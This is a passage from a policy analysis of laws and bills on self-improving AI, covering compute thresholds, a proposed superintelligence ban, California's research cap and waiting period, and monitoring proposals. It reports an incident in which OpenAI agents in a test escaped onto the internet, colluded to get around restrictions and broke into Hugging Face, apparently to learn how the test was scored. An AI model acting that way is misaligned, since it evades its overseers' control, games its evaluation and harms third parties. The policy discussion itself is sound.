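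| Who can change the compute threshold | The Commission | The legislature | The legislature |

### Why all three laws count compute

These legislatures used training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, not because they thought computation was dangerous in itself. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls it "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's abilities, and acknowledges that people may understand those abilities fully only after the model's release, but developers can work out compute beforehand.

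California's reasons are similar. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to favour ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A test of whether a model can automate AI research would do badly on all three criteria. New York adopted California's definition, so companies don't have to work out their status twice.

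The approximation gets worse as algorithms improve. Suppose that today a model needs 10^26 FLOP of training to reach a certain level of skill at AI research. If researchers then make training ten times as efficient, the same skill needs

10^26 / 10 = 10^25 FLOP.

The new model is just as capable but uses a tenth of the compute in California's and New York's thresholds. It also falls just outside the EU's presumption, which applies only above 10^25. Another tenfold gain would reduce the compute to 10^24.

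Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall tenfold in just over two years. If AI doubled the pace of these improvements, the compute needed would fall ninefold a year, and tenfold in just over a year. The thresholds would therefore go out of date fastest if recursive self-improvement were working.

The largest developers would probably keep training some models above the thresholds, so they would still have some duties under the laws. But SB 53's duties on internal use apply to a company's frontier models, which the law defines by compute. A company could therefore do its AI research with a smaller, more efficient model below the threshold and leave that model out of its reports.

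A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^25 FLOP, and many of their models will be far from the most advanced. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms would cover even more of these models.

The laws also differ in which compute they count. Recital 111 includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data that an AI produces). SB 53 mentions the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other changes to the model, but not synthetic data. Suppose a lab spends 8 × 10^25 operations having one model write training data, then 4 × 10^25 training a second model on it. The EU's method gives a total of 1.2 × 10^26. A literal reading of SB 53 gives 4 × 10^25, which is under its threshold. This omission is significant because producing data for a successor is one of the main ways AI can improve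 AI.

The EU has the best remedy on paper, because the Commission can designate a capable model regardless of its compute and can change the threshold without a new Act. But the Commission has to learn that a model is dangerous before designating it, which is hardest when the developer does not release the model. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, starting in January 2027, and New York's office will make its first recommendations a year later.

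### What California's suit against OpenAI can reach

General laws can apply to AI without a compute threshold. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over the Hugging Face break-in. Bonta alleges that OpenAI built its agents without the "safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect users (quoted in Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

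The two main claims Boone describes are that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety and security, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably harms or endangers the community. Neither claim depends on the model's size or on whether OpenAI had released it.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Both remedies go well beyond SB 53, which lets the state collect limited penalties but not tell a company how to contain its research models. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Being singled out is a weak defence, since a practice can be dangerous even if everyone follows it. It is a better argument for a general rule, because a court order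 against OpenAI would not bind its competitors.

The deception claim looks easier to prove, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it knew. For the nuisance claim, Bonta has to show that the company endangered the public, although the known victim was another AI company. Nuisance cases can also be very slow. Local governments in California sued lead paint makers in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

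The attorney general would also have little basis for a suit like this if a lab's agents spent a year improving its models without an escape or a false statement. Judges can sometimes stop a nuisance before it does any harm, but the state would first have to prove the danger, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

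## Bills that would ban self-improving AI

A lab could let AI do all its research and still comply with the laws in Europe, California and New York if it met their requirements on risk and reporting. Several lawmakers want to forbid this. The most ambitious proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas introduced on September 23, 2026. It would ban superintelligent AI and any system that shows one of six warning signs, the first being the ability to automate AI research. It would also pause work on the largest models and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

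The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its wording still matters because Casar has pointed to it as the model for a narrower ban.

### The break-in its sponsors cite

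In July 2026, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a way onto the internet. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Some broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

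The break-in is strong evidence that a leading company can lose control of its agents, but it is weaker evidence for a ban on self-improvement, because the agents don't seem to have been trying to build better AI. Stricter rules on containing models during tests would have addressed the break-in more directly than a ban.

The sponsors also argue that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had announced a pause in some of its training two weeks earlier. But OpenAI chose when to pause and when to resume, and the bill would take that choice away from companies.

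### What counts as superintelligence

The sponsors seem to have changed the definition before they introduced the bill. Their September 3 summary covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The text released three weeks later covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

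Because it included the word "match", the earlier wording might have banned a product that was already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the same day as the summary, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). People usually use that term for AI that is about as capable as a human.

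The newer wording still leaves open which humans to compare the AI with. Suppose a regulator picks 100 tasks, and a model beats a typical adult at 90 of them but beats a leading specialist at only 40. The model would be illegal if compared with the typical adult and legal if compared with the specialist. The choice of tasks matters too, since a list with more programming and less plumbing would favour the AI.

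The bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No one can safely test for that ability, so a regulator would have to infer it from lesser ones, such as breaking into computers or deceiving people. The bill bans several of these separately.

### The warning signs

The bill calls these lesser abilities "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill defines them as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. One is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

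Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits. The ban covers internal as well as external deployment, which avoids the dispute in Europe over whether the law applies to a model that its developer never releases. The bans on possession and funding reach much further, so a student who had downloaded a capable open model or an investor who had paid for someone else's research could be breaking the law.

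If the clauses are as broad as Roll Call's paraphrase, some of them describe old or ordinary software. In 2017 a poker program called Libratus beat four top professionals, partly by bluffing, which is a way of deceiving humans. A coding agent that writes itself a new tool has arguably modified its own functions.

The phrase "could lead to" makes the problem worse because it sets no minimum probability. If anyone builds superintelligence, it will presumably develop from ordinary abilities such as better memory and mathematical skill. If a court treated the six traits as examples, a prosecutor could therefore argue that almost any advance in AI was a precursor. The court could avoid this by treating the traits as a complete list.

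It is also unclear when a system "displays" a trait, because a model may have an ability that nobody has seen yet, and a company that tested less would see fewer precursors.

### Three systems that might automate research

The first precursor, as quoted by Reason, is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, so it would ban it mainly through this clause.

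Claude, a current coding model, writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, so it has automated a large part of the work but not the whole process. The bill doesn't define whether "automate" means doing a large part of the work or all of it.

"Greatly accelerate" is no clearer. METR thinks progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. On a simple reading, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the increase to AI, which gives a figure below 1.5. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. If a court decided that "greatly" meant 1.5 times, the outcome would depend on which estimate it accepted.

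Whether a model fell under the ban could also depend on who owned it. A model speeds up research more at a company with plenty of chips for experiments than at one without, so the same model could have the forbidden effect at one company and not at another. The word "capacity" suggests that a court should ask what the model could do in the best conditions, which would favour the prosecution.

The second system, AutoML-Zero, is much older. Google researchers published it in 2020. It built machine-learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations, tested them on small image-recognition problems, and rediscovered simple neural networks without being given the design. Other tools of that period chose the layout of widely used image-recognition models. These programs automated a real part of AI research, but hardly anyone would call them dangerous.

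The clearest case of self-improving AI is a fully automated laboratory, where AI chooses the problems, runs the experiments and trains the next model. Even then, a company could argue that no single system has the banned capability, because one model writes the code, another designs the experiments and a third judges the results. A court would probably treat a connected group of models as one system, though it might be less willing to if different companies supplied them.

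| System | "Automate" means any part of the research | "Automate" means all of it | "Greatly accelerate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, late 2026 | Banned | Legal | Depends on the measure and the cutoff |
| AutoML-Zero, 2020 | Banned | Legal | Probably legal |
| Fully automated laboratory | Banned | Banned | Almost certainly banned |

Only the acceleration test can separate today's coding models from a harmless research tool of 2020, since neither meaning of "automate" does, but the test has no numerical threshold. A bill could set one, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did with two years of progress in one year. That would make clear what to measure, though people would still argue about how to measure it.

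### A pause that ends when a department is ready

The pause is easier to apply than the ban on precursors because it relies on a compute threshold. According to Stan, it would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same threshold to trigger duties such as testing and reporting, whereas the pause would stop the work. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The pause would therefore cover new models trained with the same amount of compute as a model released more than three years ago.

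It would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing it and get final approval before deploying it publicly, Roll Call reports.

This gives the pause a condition for ending but no date. The pause on gain-of-function research also had to wait for a new policy, which took three years. Politics could lengthen or shorten the AI pause. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later, but the Senate didn't confirm a director until July 2013 because many Republicans wanted to weaken the agency first. A similar fight over a secretary for AI could keep the pause in place for years. Or a president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and adopt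 weak rules to end it early.

Even after the pause ended, a company with a charter apparently could not use a model that showed a precursor. But according to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could keep a model if it removed the forbidden trait. This might be feasible for detailed knowledge of pathogens, but it would be much harder for AI research, because the skills a model uses to fix a bug in a bank's software also help it fix a bug in training code.

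### Whether the bill outlaws today's AI

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier labs are already developing. The best evidence for this is the sponsors' own claim, made when they announced the bill, that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of precursors, so Schlangen seems to be right if the sponsors described the models accurately.

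Supporters could accept this and argue that it strengthens their case. If AI is already doing much of the research, a law passed only after an unmistakable case of self-improvement may come when the loop is already running. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* attributes a version of this argument to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. According to the petition, he says that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

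Some people at AI companies agree that the danger justifies a ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Someone who believes this would prefer a law that bans too much to one that bans too little.

Yampolskiy's argument is a good defence of fuzzy boundaries, but it works better for licensing than for criminal law, because a regulator can reverse a mistaken decision about a borderline model, while a developer who misjudges one could go to prison. The argument also doesn't reconcile a ban on today's leading models with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI. A law could ban only the most capable models, but then voters should know that "superintelligence" includes coding assistants that people use at work.

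Not everyone who worries about superintelligence supports the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Casar said that others, including some in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek such an agreement.

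### Prison for reckless violations

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Unlike a nuclear weapon, however, a model that is good at AI research could be built by accident, for example by a company training it for customer service.

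A developer's criminal liability therefore depends largely on what a prosecutor has to prove about their state of mind. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Under the Model Penal Code, a set of model rules that has influenced many American criminal laws, people act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. By that definition, a developer who carried on despite knowing of a serious risk that a model might show a precursor could be reckless, but one who had no idea that it might would not be.

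Suppose a company's own evaluators estimate a 10% chance that its next model will greatly accelerate AI research. No fixed threshold determines whether that risk is "substantial", since courts tend to consider how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. Whether the risk is "unjustifiable" depends on the benefits, so a jury could end up weighing new medicines against the chance of an intelligence explosion. Biologists face the same uncertainty over what counts as a "non-trivial likelihood", but for most of them the main penalty is losing federal funding.

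A recklessness standard matters less for the largest developers than Reason implies. OpenAI has listed building an automated AI researcher among its main goals and has announced that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the company's High threshold for self-improvement. A prosecutor might be able to prove intent from OpenAI's own publications. A recklessness standard would pose more risk to smaller developers and to people who use or modify other people's models.

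The same evidence gives companies a reason to write less down, because a safety team that measures how much its model speeds up research is also producing evidence that could be used against the company at trial. American courts limit this tactic through the rule on wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they believe it is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. But it's hard to prove why a company decided against running a test. A bill that protected companies when they promptly reported a precursor and stopped using the model would give them more reason to test for one.

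### Vague words in a criminal law

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. Judges can strike down a law that is so unclear that ordinary people have to guess at its meaning, or that lets prosecutors choose their targets as they please. A defendant would probably argue that the bill's terms "could lead to", "greatly accelerate" and "automate" are too vague.

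*Johnson v. United States* (2015) may be the most useful precedent. A clause in a federal law gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented a "serious potential risk" of injury. The Supreme Court struck down the clause because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how much risk was enough. Judges applying the phrase "could lead to" would also have to guess how much risk is enough, and they would have to imagine a technology that doesn't exist.

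*Johnson* also helps the bill's supporters. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. A prosecutor would apply "greatly accelerate" to a real model and its test results, so the phrase might survive even without a numerical threshold. The developer of a fully automated laboratory would have trouble claiming not to know that it automated AI research, though the maker of a coding assistant would have a much stronger case.

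Drug law is an even closer parallel, because chemists can slightly alter a banned drug to make a new one. A 1986 federal law therefore bans substances meant for human consumption that are "substantially similar" to certain illegal drugs in their structure and in their actual or claimed effects. Federal appeals courts have upheld the law despite its imprecise wording. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the substance was illegal, or knew the features that made it so.

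This supports Yampolskiy's claim that a criminal law can depend on expert judgement. But experts in a drug case can compare the new substance with an existing one, while no superintelligence exists yet to compare with a coding model. The drug law also requires knowledge, which makes it less likely that people will be convicted without warning. The bill requires only recklessness, which would give defendants less protection, so its definitions ought to be clearer.

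Congress could reduce the danger by letting the new department publish a list of covered models and by limiting prison to people who keep using a listed model. Developers would then know which models they could be imprisoned for using. The drawback is that nobody could be imprisoned for using a dangerous new model until officials had noticed and listed it, though the department could still fine a company or order it to stop in the meantime.

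### Whether the ban would restrict speech

Companies and researchers might also argue that the bill violates the First Amendment, because programmers communicate ideas through code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court agreed that the Constitution protects source code. The case concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online despite export controls.

That protection is limited, because code also makes machines do things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated code as speech but upheld an order that barred a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges reasoned that the government was targeting what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed. In such cases, a restriction generally must serve an important purpose and must not limit much more speech than that purpose requires.

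A ban on training or running a model would probably survive this test, since these are mainly activities rather than speech. A free-speech claim would be stronger if prosecutors charged someone for publishing research code or describing a method. Model weights probably fall in between. People can publish them like source code, but they are long lists of numbers produced by training, and nobody reads them to learn the author's opinion. The ban on possession is the hardest part to defend under this test, because it could reach academics who keep a model only to study it and write about what they find.

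### Narrower bans

In early November, a day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on November 11, Casar called for a "skinny bill" on this subject alone, according to Reason. The bill would apply "until we have better control on the situation", and Casar thought it might win some Republican votes.

A single-issue bill would not cover poker programs or raise arguments about human-level performance, but it would need the definition that the larger bill lacks. When Casar was asked how the ban would work, he referred back to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. If the single-issue bill copied the larger bill's first precursor, it would keep the part that is hardest to interpret.

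The Human Control Over AI Act, from Rep. Ro Khanna of California, would ban recursive self-improvement, as well as changes a model makes to its own objectives or shutdown controls, until an agency approves them. The second ban, which deals with autonomous self-modification, is much easier to apply than the first. A shutdown control is an identifiable piece of software or hardware, so engineers can record who changed it and when, and an inspector can check the record. The second ban also covers what a model does rather than everything it might be able to do.

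Objectives are harder to define. An AI agent told to fix a bug may decide to rewrite a test first, and nobody would want an agency to approve every intermediate goal. The bigger gap is that a model can shape its successor's objectives without changing its own, for example by writing the scoring rules used to train the successor. Khanna's separate ban on recursive self-improvement could cover this case, but only if its definition includes a model that helps build a different model. Britain's cloning law ran into similar trouble because its drafters had described one process and scientists used another.

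In California, state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a bill on December 7 that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Some other lawmakers, including California's Josh Becker, would rather monitor self-improvement first and slow it down only if a trigger condition is met.

| Proposal | What it would stop | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and any system with a precursor | Never |
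| The same bill's pause | Development of models at or above 10^25 operations | When the new department has staff and rules |
| Casar's skinny bill | Recursive self-improvement | When people have better control |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Recursive self-improvement and unapproved changes to a model's objectives or shutdown controls | When an agency approves |
| McNerney's moratorium | Self-improving AI, in California | After a limited time |

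A California moratorium could still affect much of the industry, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. But a company could move its automated research to a data center in another state, and California would have trouble regulating work done entirely elsewhere.

Another problem is that the moratorium might not take effect until January 1, 2028, almost 13 months after McNerney introduced it. Most laws that California passes in 2027 will take effect on that date unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat them as urgent.

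## Bills that would monitor self-improvement and slow it on a trigger

Lawmakers who don't want to ban self-improving AI now could require companies to report how much of AI development they have automated, and decide in advance who may slow it down and on what evidence. This delays most of the burden of regulation until there is a better reason to impose it. It also delays the argument over whether the evidence is good enough, and by then companies will have more money at stake.

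Some current proposals would only collect information. The boldest, a California bill, would start limiting research on April 1, 2027, even if nothing alarming had happened by then.

### What 1,300 AI company employees asked for

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. Its single request, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, is for the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools people would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

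On the first day, 1,134 people signed the statement, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total later passed 1,300. The signatories include Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. They signed as individuals, so the statement binds no company, but Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

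The signatories want the means to slow down in case that ever becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. They are asking a government for this because slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, criticised the statement as vague and short on argument. IFP identified three claims behind it: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. The statement offers no specific justification for any of them. When IFP looked for evidence, it found some support for the first claim but mostly qualitative arguments for the other two.

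The vagueness probably helped attract so many signatures, since people could sign without agreeing on what to do. But a legislature can't enact "pacing" without defining it, and the word could mean a limit on chips, a delay between models, a speed limit, or just more research on how to monitor data centers.

### Federal bills that would gather information

Within weeks, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced a bill in response. Their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would assign the monitoring to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models.

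*Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the sponsors' summary from Rep. George Whitesides' office, describes three changes. CAISI would track how well AI systems can develop later models by themselves. Federal evaluators would have to test this ability directly when they tested a model before its release. They could also ask the developer for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review and the methods behind those estimates. Asking for the methods is sensible because a company can change most of these figures by changing a definition.

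The bill is weak because its requests depend on testing agreements between CAISI and the companies. Whitesides describes it as applying "when frontier labs partner with federal evaluators". A company without an agreement would apparently have nothing to answer, and CAISI could only request figures, not demand them. Tests before release would also miss any model that a company keeps for itself, even though the sponsors warn that the public does not always see the most advanced systems. The summary describes no power for CAISI to slow a company down. Congress would have better evidence but would need to pass another law to act on it.

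The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would cover unreleased models. According to IFP, a company would have to report an internal model that "when unprompted" has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI development. Engineers normally tell a research agent what to do, so a company could argue that it need not report agents that had sped up research enormously, because they had never done so unprompted.

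An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code and model weights on request. Developers that refused could not deploy their models and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025.

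S. 2938 also defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could escape human control. AI that could easily be modified to have all three abilities also counts. Requiring all three makes the definition narrower than the Sanders bill's list of precursors, any one of which is enough. But the last condition describes autonomous self-modification, so it fits poorly with a system that builds a better successor without changing itself.

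If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would warn Congress and give it options for controlling the technology, including nationalisation. The bill does not specify what would happen after that. S. 2938 and the Whitesides bill, like the Sanders bill, will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after certain incidents, such as a loss of control, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). An incident is much easier to recognise than a trend, but if a lab's agents made research ten times as fast without escaping or hurting anyone, the department would have no reason to step in.

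### California's cap and waiting period

State senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) on December 7, the same day as Jerry McNerney's proposed moratorium. SB 27's sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

The bill applies to "very large frontier developers". According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company qualifies if it has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including computing and staff. Becker expects this to cover five labs. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project, so their criticisms of the bill are more informative than their praise.

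Two limits would begin on April 1, 2027:

- A cap on the share of a company's computing that goes to frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- A waiting period after the last change to a new model's weights. In that time the company could train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research.

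Both limits depend on a date and the size of the company, not on a warning sign, which avoids any argument over whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the bill does not yet specify the cap's percentage or the length of the wait, and those two numbers will determine whether it slows anyone down.

Other powers in the bill are conditional. From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of AI progress in other ways, make companies reserve a minimum share of computing for reducing risks, or delay or restrict internal deployment of models that automate AI research. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider whether a lighter measure would work. An official's judgement, rather than a test score, would therefore trigger these powers.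 The office would also review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

Companies would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between research, customers and risk reduction. The reports would also cover what their models can do and what employees say in surveys about how much AI speeds up their work.

### What the limits would do to a lab

Suppose a company uses 60 of its 100 units of computing for research, and California caps research at 40% of computing. The company would have to cut research to 40 units. Tadepalli's formula gives compute an exponent of 0.45, so if labour stayed the same, research would advance at (40/60)^0.45, or 83%, of its earlier pace. If AI agents on those same chips did all the research, labour would also fall by a third, and so would the pace of research. The cap would therefore slow research more as automation increased.

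But the company could also comply without cutting anything. If it added 50 units of computing to serve customers, its 60 research units would be 40% of a total of 150. This would be easy for a lab with many paying customers but not for one that sells very little. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon has mixed feelings about the bill because of worries about fractional caps. A cap on the absolute amount of research computing would avoid this problem, though it would also protect whichever company was already ahead in other ways.

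The waiting period lengthens each round of the self-improvement loop. If a new model takes four months to build and starts helping with its successor straight away, each round takes four months. A three-month wait would stretch that to seven months, so over 28 months the lab would complete four rounds instead of seven. The delay matters little while people do most of the research, because they can carry on with older models, but much more once AI does nearly all of it.

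Lifland and colleagues think that, on a quite optimistic estimate, the two limits together might gain a year or so. Mowshowitz also supports the bill, but would not have a year earlier, fearing that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. Mowshowitz now thinks self-improvement is close enough to justify that risk.

### Ways around the limits

The loophole that most worries Lifland and colleagues is that a company could do its research with a smaller model, because the limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough that a newly trained small model can beat larger models old enough to have passed a wait of several months.

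This requires much faster progress than the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues report. At that rate, six months of progress is worth a factor of 3^0.5, or about 1.7. A new model just under the threshold would match an older one trained with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, less than GPT-4 used in 2023. So the loophole may be smaller at first than Lifland and colleagues fear. But it would widen if AI sped up research, which is when California would most need the limits. Removing the exemption, as Lifland and colleagues recommend, seems right.

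The bill would have other gaps from the start. A start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and its discoveries might reach that developer. The bill also lets each company choose how to measure the operations it counts, so a company could pick the method that gives the smallest share for research. The uses permitted during the waiting period are also open to dispute. For example, if an engineer asks a new model to fix software that both customers and researchers rely on, it is unclear whether the engineer is using the model to improve frontier training.

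Checks on the reports would also come late. Lifland and colleagues say that independent verification would not become compulsory until October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and that the regulator could not audit companies itself in the meantime. Until then, the state would enforce the cap on computing using figures supplied by the companies themselves.

Each day of violation would bring a fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves that percentage blank too. Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, and it has no criminal penalties, so, unlike under the Sanders bill, people who misjudged a borderline case would not risk prison.

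AB 1, a companion bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, could fill some of these gaps. Mowshowitz summarises it as SB 53 with stronger enforcement, a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and evaluators embedded in the companies. It would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 does not.

The April date will be hard to meet. The legislature's session begins in earnest on January 4, which leaves less than three months, and the bill would need the two-thirds vote required for urgent measures. Governor Gavin Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra both support new AI rules, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), though Becerra might still not sign this one. Congress could also block the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill,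 the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

### Moving resources instead of stopping work

In August 2026 IFP tried to define "pacing" more exactly. Under its proposal, experts would identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work. That work could be serving customers, building applications, or research that makes further automation safer, including defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

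IFP expects AI could still improve much faster under such a system than it does today. It also argues that governments without a plan may do something worse in a crisis, such as banning data centers, which would take away computing people need for defence.

For measures that governments might adopt before anyone crosses a threshold, IFP proposes five tests. Each measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
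- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

Becker's bill does fairly well on the first two tests, since it limits research at only a handful of companies and lets them sell new models during the waiting period. It does badly on the third, because the cap would slow research from April even if the danger never came. A critic could also object under the last test that the emergency services office would gain wide powers over an industry.

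The weight the third test deserves depends on how soon the danger might arrive. IFP cites a simple METR model that predicts the automation of over 99% of AI research tasks in 2032, while Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027. Starting with measures that nobody will regret makes sense if the danger is five years away, but if it is one year away, building expertise and waiting for a threshold could take all the available time.

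The proposal is also less binding than its if-then form suggests, because crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources. CAISI would write the guidelines, but IFP says that companies and the government needn't follow them exactly or commit to carrying them out. IFP sees the main value in the planning itself. Planning may well be useful, but a company under pressure from a rival could consider moving its resources and then decide not to.

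IFP lists many figures that would help people judge how far automation has gone, but recommends that companies publish most of them voluntarily. It wants legal duties mainly for risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the principles companies train their models to follow. A government that relied on these disclosures might not find out that a company had crossed a threshold.

### Safeguards that leave the pace alone

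Slowing down is not the only response a trigger could set off. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Clymer, Duan and colleagues propose four safeguards for when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. The developer should:

- thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how it trains, tests and checks its systems, even when AI does this work
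- be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse its computers, for example by starting unauthorised training runs
- quickly tell its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research
- have security good enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing its critical software.

These safeguards deal with dangers that a cap on computing would miss. A company could comply with Becker's cap by keeping its research share at 39% and still have no employee who understands how its newest model learned to pass the safety tests. The monthly reports would show how the company used its chips, but not whether anyone was following the work. The duty to understand might also slow a company down, because research could go only as fast as people could follow it.

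OpenAI's slow discovery of the July break-in suggests that even the modest goal of detecting misuse is hard to meet.

"Significantly automate or accelerate" is about as vague as the wording of the Sanders bill, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic may already have met the condition. But the vagueness does less harm here. If a government applies these safeguards a year too early, companies spend money on security and oversight that they would soon need anyway, whereas stopping research a year too early may delay new medicines and let rivals abroad catch up. A trigger can be looser when acting on a false alarm does little harm, so the same law could sensibly use a low threshold for reporting and security and a higher one for limits on research.

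### Who decides, how fast and on whose data

The proposals leave the decision to quite different people:

| Proposal | What sets it off | Who decides what to do | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
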